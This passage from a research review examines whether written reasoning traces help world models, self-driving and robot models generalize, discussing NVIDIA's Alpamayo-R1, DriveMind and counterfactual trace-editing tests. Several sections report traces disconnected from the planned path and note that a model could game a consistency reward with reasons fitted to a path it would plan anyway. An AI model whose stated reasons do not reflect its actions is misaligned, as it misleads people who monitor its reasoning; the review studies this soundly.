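The random-walk model was much more robust. It still completed at least half its routes when detours replaced three quarters of its turns. It was larger than the shortest-route model and had more data, but size is probably not the main reason. A third model was just as large and also had far more data than the shortest-route model, but handled detours no better than that model did. It was trained on near-optimal routes, which rarely show what happens after a wrong turn, whereas random walks show this constantly. Similarly,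 in the board game Othello, a model trained on random games coped with forced moves, but one trained on championship games did not. Driving data has the same weakness, since it comes mostly from competent drivers who seldom get into trouble.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

A follow-up study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tests for a world model by examining how a network learns new tasks. If the network represents its domain through certain underlying variables, it should use them when generalizing from a few examples of a new task. The researchers call this test an inductive bias probe, since "inductive bias" means a learner's tendency to prefer some generalizations over others.

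Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the two masses multiplied together and divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that had learned this law from the orbits should have needed little further training, but the transformer's force predictions were poor. The researchers searched for the formula that best described these predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different, nonsensical formulas. The same search yielded Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

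The Othello experiment suggests that such networks instead learn roughly what they need for their original task, predicting the next move. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board from the moves played, its reconstruction was often wrong but allowed the same legal next moves as the real board. Models that did better on the probe also adapted better to new tasks that depended on the board, such as judging which player had more pieces.

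Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure with orbits to the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network started training with no information about which positions were close together. It learned this only partly, and without accurate distances it could not calculate gravity. Liu and colleagues instead entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the training inputs, which stopped small errors from building up over a long prediction.

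With these two changes, the network learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done. It learned to represent Newtonian forces only after the researchers also limited its input to the most recent positions. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's last two positions are enough to determine the next one. A network given the whole orbit can extend the curve, but with only the last few positions it has to find another method. This resembles the driving result that de Haan and colleagues cite, in which access to the car's recent path improved predictions but made the driving worse.

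So a network can learn a causal mechanism from observations, at least for one idealised planet circling a fixed sun. It did so without writing any reasons, and it succeeded because the researchers limited the information available to it. They knew what limit to choose because they already knew what kind of law they were looking for. Developers of a driving system have no comparably simple law to guide them.

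### Letter puzzles

Writing out steps might help a model recombine what it knows. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that this helps only on problems close to the training data. They trained language models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. In each problem, the model has to apply two operations in a row, and it writes the intermediate string before its answer.

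The models got the steps and the answer right every time on combinations of operations from the training data. Zhao and colleagues then trained models on three of the four possible combinations and tested them on the fourth, which moves the first letter to the end twice. The reasoning steps were right every time, but the final answer was almost always wrong, so the full output was correct in 0.01% of cases.

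Models trained on one order of the two operations and tested on the other showed the opposite pattern, getting every answer right and every reasoning trace wrong. The order doesn't affect the answer, since ABCD becomes OPQN whether the letters change first or move first. In these experiments, a correct trace was neither sufficient nor necessary for a correct answer.

Other shifts were just as damaging. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, often adding or dropping letters so that the length matched their training data. Models trained on problems with one number of steps could not solve problems with a different number. Stray symbols in the question also lowered accuracy. Zhao and colleagues saw similar trends when they fine-tuned two existing models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

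These results show that chain-of-thought can fail under a small shift, but they don't show that it is useless there. The main comparisons are between reasoning models in different conditions, and a model that answers directly might have done no better. The puzzle also gives a model unusually little reason to treat the operations as separate parts that it can rearrange, because there are only two operations and three combinations to learn from. The models quickly learned the new combination once the researchers added examples of it amounting to about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. Developers can use this fix only if they know which examples are missing, and for rare hazards they often don't.

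### Which kind of trace helps a model navigate

*In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues, 2026) compares different kinds of reasoning with one another and with no reasoning. The task is FrozenLake, in which a player must cross a grid to reach a treasure without stepping into a lake. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 maps of up to 6 by 6 squares. They then tested it on maps of up to 10 by 10, including some where the treasure was farther away than in any training map.

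The reasoning traces came in several formats. A description gives a reason for each move, such as going left because a hole blocks the direct way up. A coordinate trace lists the positions of the player, treasure and holes after each move, without giving reasons. A third format follows A*, a standard search algorithm, and records which squares the search has visited and which it has yet to explore. In the results below, the model received the map itself as a list of coordinates.

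| Reasoning trace | Familiar map sizes | Larger maps | Larger maps with a more distant treasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 60% | 7% |
| Description | 91% | 59% | 9% |
| Coordinates | 93% | 88% | 75% |
| Coordinates and description | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| A* search | 98% | 89% | 74% |

On familiar maps, all the models did well and the choice of trace made only a modest difference. When the treasure was distant, the model that wrote only descriptions did hardly better than the one that wrote nothing, while coordinate traces raised accuracy about tenfold. The useful content was an up-to-date record of where things were. The descriptions, which gave a reason for each move and are closest to what people usually mean by causal reasoning, helped little on their own. They did help this model when it also recorded positions, but adding them to coordinates lowered accuracy on the same test in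 two of three newer Qwen models. Trace length does not explain the results, since the A* traces were the longest but did not give the best results on the larger maps.

Training on more varied solutions also helped. Most maps have several good routes, and when Neuhaus and colleagues trained on all the shortest ones instead of one per map, accuracy with a distant treasure rose from 83% to 91%. In a separate test that kept every map at 10 by 10 and changed only the distance, accuracy rose from 55% to 85%. The training maps were the same, so the improvement came from seeing more ways to solve them.

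Two findings are less encouraging for robots and cars. When the model received the map as a picture, it solved at most 3% of the hardest maps, with or without descriptions. A rival system, LatentUM, works somewhat like a world model because it generates an internal image of the map after each move. It solved 99% of the familiar maps but only 4% of the hardest.

The gains also disappeared when the route became more complicated. On larger maps, the A* model succeeded 11% of the time when the shortest route needed five turns and 1% of the time when it needed eight. It succeeded on 17% of maps that required movement in all four directions, but training on another 1,000 maps of that kind raised this to 55%.

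### Combining familiar steps

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, give a theoretical account of when chain-of-thought should transfer. A model may never have seen a nine-step problem, but if it knows each step it can apply them one after another. Suppose the problem has T steps, the model writes k tokens (pieces of text) per step, and R_i is its average error on step i in the training conditions. Let d_i be the most by which the change of conditions can alter that error, for any model of the type considered. Then

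error on the whole problem ≤ C · k · [(R_1 + d_1) + … + (R_T + d_T)],

where C does not depend on the number of steps. If only the combination of steps is new, every d_i is zero and the model can solve the problem as long as it rarely makes a mistake on a single step. If the steps themselves are unfamiliar, the d_i may be large and the guarantee is worth little.

They tested this by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on strings of Greek letters and five operations, such as reversing a string or doubling each symbol. Some models learned to write the result of every operation, and others learned to give only the final answer. The table shows accuracy on new problems of increasing length.

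| Training problems | Model writes steps | 3 operations | 5 operations | 7 operations | 9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | Yes | 92% | 63% | 36% | 22% |
| One operation | No | 11% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| Three operations | Yes | 99% | 96% | 89% | 79% |
| Three operations | No | 76% | 30% | 11% | 5% |

The models had the same starting point and the same problems, so the comparison is good evidence that the reasoning caused the improvement. For the models trained on three operations, the gap was 23 percentage points on problems of familiar length and 74 on problems three times as long.

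The five operations include moving the first symbol to the end, which Zhao and colleagues' models could not do twice in a row. In one of Liang and colleagues' experiments, this operation appeared in training only on its own. The model that wrote out its steps still solved 80% of nine-step problems, compared with 10% for the model that didn't. The two studies' results may differ because Liang and colleagues used more operations, taught them singly as well as in combination, and had the model write down which operations remained. These explanations are more likely than starting from an existing model, which can't fully explain the difference because Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned existing models.

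When Liang and colleagues removed the list of remaining operations and the input to each step from the traces, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%. As in FrozenLake, the model did better when the trace recorded its progress.

Accuracy still fell faster with length than it would with a constant error rate per step. The model solved 99.3% of three-step problems, which implies a mistake on about 0.2% of steps. At that rate it would solve 98% of nine-step problems, but it solved only 79%. Individual steps must therefore be harder in longer problems, perhaps because the strings and the lists of remaining operations are longer than any in training.

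Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on 30,000 school mathematics problems and tested them on GSM8K, a standard set of word problems. Llama2-7B scored 39% when trained with written steps and 8% when trained on answers alone. Qwen2.5-3B scored 79% and 19%, but this gap exaggerates the benefit of reasoning. Qwen had scored 64% before fine-tuning, so training on answers alone had damaged an ability it already had.

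They then selected training problems that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of the answer. Llama's accuracy stayed between 37% and 39%, and Qwen's at about 79%. The shifts were mild, because all the training problems came from a collection closely related to GSM8K. They also included no answer-only model under the same shifts, so the result doesn't show that reasoning kept accuracy stable.

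### What tolerance of wrong steps implies

Liang and colleagues also damaged the reasoning in the training data. In half of the mathematics problems, they deleted one step or changed its number. Llama's accuracy fell only from 39% to 38%, and Qwen's from 79% to 76%. On the Greek-letter task, corrupting up to 20% of the training steps made almost no difference.

The damage was random and most of the steps were still correct, so the models could learn the right pattern from the majority and then write correct steps of their own during the test. The result therefore doesn't show that the content of the steps is unimportant or that models benefit merely from writing something. Content did matter in the same study, where removing the record of progress lowered scores by 17 percentage points on seven-step problems. Neither result shows whether a model depends on its own steps when it answers.

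Occasional mistakes in reasoning data may therefore do little harm. This doesn't apply to systematic faults, such as those NVIDIA criticised in existing driving traces, because a model can learn a fault that many traces share as easily as anything else.

### Which shifts chain-of-thought survives

The three studies of chain-of-thought conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Models that write out their steps can handle longer problems, larger maps and new combinations of familiar operations if their training was varied and the trace records the current state. They do badly when a step is unfamiliar, such as when a string has a length that was absent from training. This is roughly what Liang and colleagues' bound implies.

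The results on FrozenLake maps with many turns are harder to explain. The model almost always failed on them, even though every move is as simple as in training and the A* search follows the same rules on every map. Longer searches may produce lists that the model can't manage reliably. Whatever the reason, a developer who knew that each step was familiar would have been wrong to expect success.

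All of these experiments measure accuracy rather than safety. FrozenLake comes closest to a safety test, since the player can fall into a lake. But a plan that leads into the water and a plan that stops short of the treasure both count as failures, so a model that stopped whenever it was unsure would score no better than a reckless one. A model that solves 91% of the hardest maps could still be unsafe, depending on how it fails on the other 9%. Kang and colleagues' measure likewise treats overestimates and underestimates of speed as equally bad, although underestimating the speed of an oncoming car is usually more dangerous.

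## Cars and robots trained with and without written reasoning

Developers can measure what written reasoning contributes to a driving model by training two copies on the same recordings and teaching only one to write reasons. They can do this even though nobody can list everything the model has learned from, whereas researchers can do so for a letter puzzle.

### Learning to write before acting

A vision-language-action model usually starts out as a vision-language model, which takes in images and text as tokens and produces text as tokens. To make it drive, developers add tokens that stand for movements, such as a certain amount of braking. They train the model on recordings of human drivers, and it learns to use the camera images and the car's recent motion to predict the path the driver took next.

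To train a model that reasons, developers insert a reasoning trace before the path, so that each training example has this order:

images → recent motion → reasons → path

The model learns to predict the reasons and the path, each from everything that comes before it. On the road, it writes its reasons first, then plans the path with access to those reasons, the images and the recent motion. Because it also has the images and motion, it doesn't have to use the reasons it wrote.

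The recordings don't include the drivers' reasons. Developers add reasons later, usually with the help of another AI model that looks at what the driver did and works out a likely explanation. These explanations are informed guesses, since nobody asked the drivers.

The fairest comparison for a reasoning model is a second model built from the same starting model and trained on the same recordings without the written reasons. A model from another company would also differ in size, cameras and training data. Even matched models differ in more than their reasoning, because the reasoning model does more computing before each decision, and the written reasons it trains on contain information about traffic from the model that generated them.

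### How NVIDIA built its causal traces

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* gives the most detailed public account of a comparison between matched models trained with and without written reasoning. NVIDIA had found vague and irrelevant reasons in existing data sets, so it restricted what a reasoning trace could contain.

It first selected video clips in which the driver made a clear decision, such as yielding to a pedestrian or changing lanes. In each clip it marked the moment of decision. For sudden events, this was about half a second before the car started to respond.

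The decision had to come from a fixed list of 15 options. Seven concern speed, including following the car ahead, yielding and stopping at a red light. Eight concern position, including turning, changing lanes and moving over within the lane to give an obstacle more room. Each clip could have at most one speed decision and one position decision. "Be cautious" is not on the list, so a trace could not give it as the decision.

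The causes could be anything relevant, from a cyclist to a lane marking, but they had to be visible in the two seconds before the marked moment. Human annotators first watched those two seconds and noted what might matter. They then watched the next six seconds, identified what the driver did and wrote a trace using the causes they had already noted. This order kept them from explaining a decision by something that happened after it.

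Annotators also had to choose the immediate cause over background conditions. If a car was third in the queue at a red light, they had to attribute its stop to the car in front rather than the light. A hypothetical intervention supports this choice, because if the light turned green and the car in front stayed put, the driver would still have to wait.

People produced or verified only about a tenth of the traces. NVIDIA generated the rest with large vision-language models such as GPT-5. It told the models to take causes from the first two seconds, but also gave them the next six seconds and the driver's path so that they could identify the decision. These traces therefore keep later events out of the stated causes only if the model followed the instruction. The data set had 700,000 clips.

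To check the traces, NVIDIA had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about the decision, the causes and the link between them. GPT-5's answers agreed with human judgments 92% of the time. On this measure, the structured traces scored more than twice as high as free-form ones on cause and effect. NVIDIA's published comparisons don't include a driving model trained on the free-form traces, so they don't show whether the better account of causes leads to better driving.

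### Three stages of training

NVIDIA started from Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model it had trained on questions about the physical world. In the first stage, the model learned to plan movements by predicting the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path at 64 points over about six seconds. NVIDIA also trained a smaller network to turn the main model's internal state into a smooth path, because producing the path one token at a time would be too slow for a moving car.

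In the second stage, the model learned to reason by imitating the reasoning traces and drivers' paths for the 700,000 clips. NVIDIA found that after imitation alone, the model sometimes cited things that weren't in the scene, and its path sometimes contradicted its reasoning. In one example, the reasoning trace had the car stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but the planned path stopped halfway and never resumed.

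The third stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several answers and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. NVIDIA used three rewards. For the first, a large reasoning model scored each trace from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the trace in the data set. For the second, a simple program checked whether the planned path matched the actions described in the trace. The third favoured paths that stayed close to the human driver's, were smooth and avoided collisions.

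### Results for the twins

NVIDIA trained three versions of its driving model on the same clips. One planned only a path, one first named the basic manoeuvres it would make, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and one first wrote a full causal trace. NVIDIA began with open-loop testing, which compares a planned path with the one a human driver took. Each version proposed six paths, and its error was the average distance between the human's path and the closest of the six.

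| Test | Model size (parameters) | Path only | Manoeuvres, then path | Causal trace, then path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips, no route given | 0.5 billion | 0.971 m | 0.988 m | 0.955 m |
| Ordinary clips, no route given | 3 billion | 0.976 m | 0.927 m | 0.908 m |
| Ordinary clips, route given | 0.5 billion | 0.834 m | 0.821 m | 0.794 m |
| Hard clips, route given | 0.5 billion | 0.994 m | 0.928 m | 0.868 m |

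The model with causal traces had the lowest error every time. Its error was about 5% lower than the path-only version's on ordinary clips with a route and nearly 13% lower on hard clips (NVIDIA reports 12%). This fits the idea that reasoning matters most in unfamiliar situations. But just over half of the improvement on hard clips also appeared in the model that only named its manoeuvres, so explaining causes accounts for at most the rest, about six centimetres.

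Some of that improvement might come from the extra computing. Writing the trace took 70 of the 99 milliseconds that Alpamayo-R1 needed for each decision, while the path-only model needed 29 in total. A developer could instead use that time to run a larger model that writes no trace. In a separate experiment on general driving data, NVIDIA reduced error by 11% by enlarging the model from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters.

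The error measure is a weak guide to safety, and it is calculated from only the best of six paths, although the car can drive only one.

In closed-loop testing, the system drives and its actions affect what happens next. NVIDIA ran such tests on 75 difficult 20-second scenes in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real scenes from recordings. The January 2026 version of *Alpamayo-R1* reports that the reasoning model had 35% fewer close encounters with other road users than its path-only twin. The first version, from October 2025, reported a 35% reduction in road departures instead. According to the news article *Training Cars to Reason*, close encounters occurred in 17% of scenes without reasoning and 11% with it.

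In 75 scenes, that is roughly 13 encounters compared with 8. The October version gave margins of 3 and 2 percentage points for these two percentages, so the ranges do not overlap, but a difference of about five scenes is not much evidence about rare accidents.

In the October version, NVIDIA also measured the average distance the car drove between incidents, which rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres with reasoning. The difference almost disappeared when NVIDIA left out encounters in which another vehicle hit or nearly hit the car from behind, with distances of 0.86 and 0.87 kilometres. Simulated traffic in these tests repeats its recorded movements whatever the car does, so a car that slows down unexpectedly can be hit from behind. The reasoning model may mainly have been better at keeping pace with the recorded traffic.

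### Better reasons and safer paths

The effects of the reinforcement learning rewards also bear on how closely reasoning and safety are connected. NVIDIA added the rewards one at a time and measured the model's most likely path:

| Training | Path error | Grade for reasoning (0 to 5) | Share of paths that match the reasons | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
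| With reward for reasoning | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| With rewards for reasoning and matching | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| With rewards for reasoning, matching and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the reasoning made the traces much better but the paths slightly less accurate, and the two disagreed more often. If the path had depended closely on the trace, better traces should have led to better paths. However, close encounters became somewhat rarer, so the evidence is mixed.

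The largest reduction in close encounters came when NVIDIA penalised collisions directly, which left the grade for reasoning almost unchanged. NVIDIA could apply the same penalty to a path-only model but does not report doing so. The reduction from 6.9% to 3.7% therefore does not show a benefit of reasoning.

Rewarding the model for matching its trace to its path improved the paths, and it makes the traces more useful for predicting what the car is about to do. But a consistent trace is not necessarily faithful, because the model can also earn this reward by writing reasons that suit a path it was going to plan anyway. Only changing the trace and checking whether the path changes would reveal this.

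### Alpamayo's successors

NVIDIA has since released several larger and smaller models. Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, takes input from up to seven cameras, and can answer questions about a scene or write traces for training other models. On 913 simulated scenes, NVIDIA reports an AlpaSim score of 1.50 ± 0.13, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10 for its predecessor, Alpamayo 1.5. NVIDIA defined this score for Alpamayo-R1 as the average number of kilometres between incidents. The ranges overlap, and the two models' open-loop errors are almost identical, at 0.911 and 0.916 metres.

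NVIDIA gives no result for a version of Alpamayo 2 Super trained without reasoning, so the model's scores don't measure what the reasoning contributes. On NVIDIA's own benchmark for reasoning about driving, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433 and GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scored 0.502.

NVIDIA intends a model this large not to run in a car but to serve as a teacher, from which developers can train compact models for the vehicle's computer. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), from November, addresses that step. In December, NVIDIA (2026) extended the Alpamayo approach from driving to robot navigation. Developers had downloaded the models more than 400,000 times by the release of Alpamayo 2, according to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*.

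A much simpler system has since scored higher than both Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes the system, a camera-only driving policy with 68 million parameters that trains in under a day on a single machine with eight graphics processors. KE:SAI designed the training to counter the copycat problem, in which a policy repeats its recent motion instead of responding to the road. This is a form of the causal confusion that de Haan and colleagues described.

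The result shows that a system that isn't a large language model can beat a large reasoning model on this benchmark, and that training against a known shortcut is a serious alternative to written reasons. But the two systems differ in nearly every way, so reasoning may still help Alpamayo.

### Driving blind on DriveMind

In October 2025, Song and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore tested whether the reasoning in such models influences the path. They built DriveMind, a set of about 50,000 examples from nuPlan, a large collection of real driving records. GPT-4.1 wrote a reasoning trace for each example. It was given accurate data about the scene and the path the driver went on to take, but was told not to mention that it had been given the future path. People reviewed a random tenth of the traces.

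DriveMind keeps the model's inputs separate so researchers can remove one at a time. The model receives camera images and three kinds of text: the vehicle's current state (such as its speed), its recent positions, and its navigation goal. Song and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with different inputs, some with reasoning traces and some without.

They tested the versions on 2,800 scenes and scored them from 0 to 100. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision with another road user, leaves the drivable area or makes too little progress. Otherwise the score depends on things like speed, comfort and how close the car came to a collision. These are the closed-loop results for plans three seconds long:

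| Version | Score | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, all inputs | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| No reasoning, all inputs | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| No reasoning, no camera images | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| Reasoning, without recent positions | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| Reasoning, without recent positions or vehicle state | 81.32 | 5.27% |
| Reasoning, without recent positions, vehicle state or navigation | 79.19 | 6.58% |

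The first three versions scored practically the same. The version without camera images could not detect traffic lights, pedestrians or other cars, yet it scored as well as the version that received every input and wrote out its reasoning. It must have computed its path from its recent motion and its destination.

The collision ratio is slightly lower with reasoning, but the difference is about 11 scenes in 2,800, which could easily be chance. When Song and colleagues trained a different base model, LLaVA, the version with reasoning had more collisions (3.05%) than the version with neither reasoning nor images (2.09%).

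Removing the text inputs did far more harm than removing the reasoning, which is why Song and colleagues regard the reasoning as a byproduct. However, they did not test a version with neither, so we don't know whether the reasoning helped once the text inputs were gone. The nearest substitute is Omnidrive, a rival method. Song and colleagues split its traces into separate tasks, so the model learned to analyse scenes but did not write reasons before its path. Without the text inputs, it scored 79.69, about the same as the reasoning model's 79.19. This suggests that writing reasons before the path added little even then.

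### Reinforcement learning did not repair it

Song and colleagues then tried to strengthen the link between the model's reasons and its path with reinforcement learning on 1,000 further examples. The reasoning model's score fell slightly, from 92.38 to 91.74. They also applied reinforcement learning to a model that had not trained on DriveMind's traces and had to develop its own reasoning. Its score rose from 36.99 to 84.51. When they repeated this without the text inputs, the model scored only 55.44 and had a collision ratio of 20%.

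They take this as strong evidence that the disconnect persists even after training designed to remove it. But their rewards were for accurate positions, accurate speeds and the correct format, and none depended on the content of the reasons or on whether the path matched them. A model could earn all three rewards by copying its recent motion and writing irrelevant text in the right format. The result shows that rewarding good paths does not make a model use its reasons. It has little bearing on NVIDIA's method, which directly rewards agreement between the reasons and the path.

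Attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one in a transformer, give a partial view of what the model uses. When the model was writing its path, 27% of its final-layer attention went to the text inputs, 19% to its own reasoning and 2% to the images. Song and colleagues interpret this as near-total separation between reasoning and planning, but 19% seems too large a share for that description. Attention is also a poor measure of influence, because a model can attend to a token without changing its answer.

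### The perturbation probe

In a more direct test, Song and colleagues changed the models' input to indicate that the car was also moving sideways at a tenth of its forward speed, but kept the camera images the same. This shifted the end of the planned path sideways by 8.71 metres for the reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning and by 7.58 metres for Omnidrive. Either shift is enough to take a car out of its lane and across the next one.

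Some movement would be reasonable. If a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour really drifted sideways at a tenth of that speed, it would end up about 4 metres to the side after three seconds. But a good planner would steer against the drift, and these models planned paths that deviated by more than that.

The probe therefore shows that the models depend heavily on the reported motion. By itself, it doesn't show that they ignore their reasoning, since a plan can depend on both. Running the same probe on an otherwise identical model trained to output only a path would also have been useful. If that model's path had moved even further, this would have shown that the reasoning had a stabilising effect.

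Further tests provide better evidence that the written reasoning can be disconnected from the planned path. Song and colleagues mirrored the car's recent positions, so that a car that had been merging from the left appeared to have come from the right. Both models reversed the direction of their planned manoeuvre, but the reasoning model's text often still supported the original direction, such as a left turn when the path went right. In another scene, the car was waiting at a red light with pedestrians nearby. When the model was given a false sideways speed, its text still correctly called for the car to stay where it was, but the planned path swerved to the side, so someone monitoring only the text would have had no warning of the swerve.

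### Why NVIDIA and DriveMind reach different results

The studies contradict each other less directly than their conclusions suggest. NVIDIA's traces are short, about 40 tokens, and each leads to one decision from a fixed list. DriveMind's traces describe the weather, signs, vehicles and pedestrians before reaching a decision, so the useful part may be harder for a model to pick out. NVIDIA also trained on far more data. Its reasoning clips alone outnumber DriveMind's examples 14 to 1.

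The choice of test probably matters more. DriveMind's training and test scenes come from the same collection, and most show familiar situations. A car that copies its recent motion will usually do the right thing, and this shortcut works nearly as well in the test as in training. When a model without cameras scores as well as one with them, the test can't show whether a model understands the scene. The finding that reasoning adds nothing therefore holds for ordinary driving, but it doesn't show whether reasoning would help when copying recent motion leads to a crash.

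NVIDIA's hard clips are closer to unfamiliar conditions. They come from regions the company kept out of the training data, and they include rare events. But hard clips aren't necessarily unfamiliar. NVIDIA chose its reasoning data for its clear decisions about traffic lights, construction sites and pedestrians, situations where it also expects reasoning to help. The improvement may therefore come partly from extra training on known kinds of difficulty. Neither study measures how the benefit of reasoning changes as conditions move further from training.

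The evaluators also had different interests. NVIDIA, which sells hardware and software for self-driving cars, tested its own model and used driving data that outsiders cannot fully inspect. Song and colleagues had no product to defend, but they designed DriveMind to expose a disconnect and interpreted some ambiguous results, such as the attention figures, as evidence of one.

NVIDIA's evidence supports the weakest of the three claims, that reasoning systems perform better, in difficult scenes, while DriveMind's evidence is neutral on this claim in ordinary scenes. NVIDIA's twin models also give some support to the claim that adding traces causes the improvement, as long as this includes everything the model learns from the traces during training. Neither study isolates the effect of the traces' causal content. NVIDIA's comparison of causal traces with manoeuvre names comes closest, but the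 causal traces are also longer and contain more information about the scene.

Other developers noticed the disconnect before DriveMind. Li and colleagues tried to repair it with Drive-R1, published in June 2025. They had found that driving models relied on past motion and that the models' reasons often did not fit the planned path. They trained a small vision-language model on a mixture of long and short reasoning traces, then used reinforcement learning to reward it when its reasoning ended in an accurate path and the right manoeuvre. It planned more accurately than comparable models on nuScenes, a widely used set of driving records. That result does not show that its plans followed from its reasoning, because the rewards again depend on the outcome and a model can earn them by using its recent motion as a shortcut. *Alpamayo-R1* lists Drive-R1 among earlier reasoning systems and criticises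 most of them for free-form reasoning that is not tied to the car's actions.

### Robots that describe what they are about to do

Robot researchers tried a similar method before Alpamayo. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski and colleagues, 2024) introduced reasoning traces that cover the robot's body and surroundings as well as the task. Before each movement, the model writes a plan, its current step, the direction the arm should move, and the positions of relevant objects in the camera image. To pick up a cup, for instance, it would write where the cup and gripper are and that the arm should move down and to the left.

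Existing robot recordings contained no written reasoning, so Zawalski and colleagues generated it automatically. They used other trained models to extract features from each recording, then turned the results into text. The robot's model learned to predict this text and then the movement, as in the driving models. Without any new robot recordings, this raised the success rate of OpenVLA, then a leading open robot model, by 28 percentage points on tasks that required generalization, such as handling new objects or instructions.

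That gain is much larger than the ones in driving, but task success is not the same as safety. The traces also contain little causal explanation and mostly record where things are and what comes next, like the coordinate traces that helped Neuhaus and colleagues' models cross a frozen lake.

Writing so much text before every movement slows the robot down. This led to *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), which asks why the traces help and whether a robot still needs to write them once training is over. Chen and colleagues considered three explanations:

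- Learning to write the traces might improve the model's internal representation of the scene. To predict where the cup is, a model has to represent its position, and it can use this knowledge whether or not it writes anything.
- The traces might act as a curriculum. A model could first learn the easy step from "move left" to the matching arm movement, and then work up to choosing movements directly from images.
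- Longer text gives the model more computing before it acts. If this were the whole explanation, the content of the text would hardly matter.

Researchers trained simplified versions of the model to separate these effects. Learning to produce the reasoning traces improved the model's internal representations. The model made better use of those representations when it could also refer to the traces while learning to choose movements.

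Chen and colleagues then designed two training methods that use reasoning traces but let the robot act without writing them. Policies trained with either method did considerably better than those trained without reasoning, and the robot could act about three times as fast as one that wrote out its reasoning every time. Much of the benefit therefore comes from what the model learns during training, and the robot often doesn't need to write its reasoning when it acts.

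The same could be true of cars, but NVIDIA's comparison doesn't separate the effect of training on traces from the effect of writing them while driving. Testing a third version that trained on the traces but planned its path without writing any would separate the two. If that version drove as well as Alpamayo-R1, skipping the traces could save 70 milliseconds per decision, in which a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about two metres. But the car would then leave no written reasons for a person or a monitoring program to check.

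## Changing the reasoning to see whether the action changes

To test whether a trained model uses the trace it has just written, researchers change that model's trace or the scene in front of it and see what happens to the action. This is the same kind of intervention as switching on the brake light by hand. Comparing matched models can't show whether a model uses its own trace.

### What each test can show

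Foutter and colleagues give a strict definition of a trace that acts as a mediator. Their driving model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names a decision such as "turn right" and then plans a path. Suppose someone overwrites the named decision with another one, d′. The trace is a full mediator only if

p(path | do(decision = d′), image, earlier text) = p(path | d′),

which means that the image has no further influence on the path once the decision is set. A car that met this condition exactly would drive badly, since the words "turn right" don't give the position of the kerb and the car needs its cameras to steer. A more realistic requirement is that the path should go the way the edited trace says.

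The simplest test is to remove the reasoning trace. If the action stays the same, the model didn't need the trace in that situation. If the action changes, the reason may only be that the model has always had text in that position and behaves oddly without it. The actions of *DeepThinkVLA*, a robot policy, depended on the text without following its meaning. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports that removing the trace changed 18.6% of the robot's short action sequences, and replacing it with gibberish changed 22.2%. Inverting the statement about what the gripper should do changed 18.8%, but moved the gripper's approach to the target by an average of only 0.1 millimetres.

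A better test replaces the trace with a meaningful but wrong one and compares the effect with that of a harmless rewording. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, calculate

effect of meaning = (path change after a wrong trace) − (path change after a paraphrase).

If reversing the decision in the reasoning trace moves the car's path by 1 metre and paraphrasing the trace moves it by 0.8, only 0.2 metres can come from the change in meaning. A large effect in the direction of the new text would show that the trace influences the path. An effect near zero would show that the trace has little or no influence, at least in the scenes tested. Manalu and colleagues tested four driving models, including Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5, and found that changing the meaning moved the path only a little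 compared with blanking the cameras. That comparison is demanding because blanking the cameras removes both the view of the road and the basis for the model's reasoning.

Researchers can also have the model act first and write its reasons afterwards, so that the reasons can't influence the action. If the model does as well this way, it doesn't need to reason before acting. But this usually requires retraining the model, which changes more than the order of its output.

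Finally, researchers can change the scene and let the model write a new trace and plan a new path. If only the path changes, the image must have affected it by some route other than the trace. If only the trace changes, as with the cyclist added to the photograph, the car's path isn't following the reasoning in the trace. If both change, the image may have changed the path through the trace, or it may have changed each separately. Researchers can distinguish these two possibilities only by editing the trace itself.

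### Wrong reasons at Li Auto

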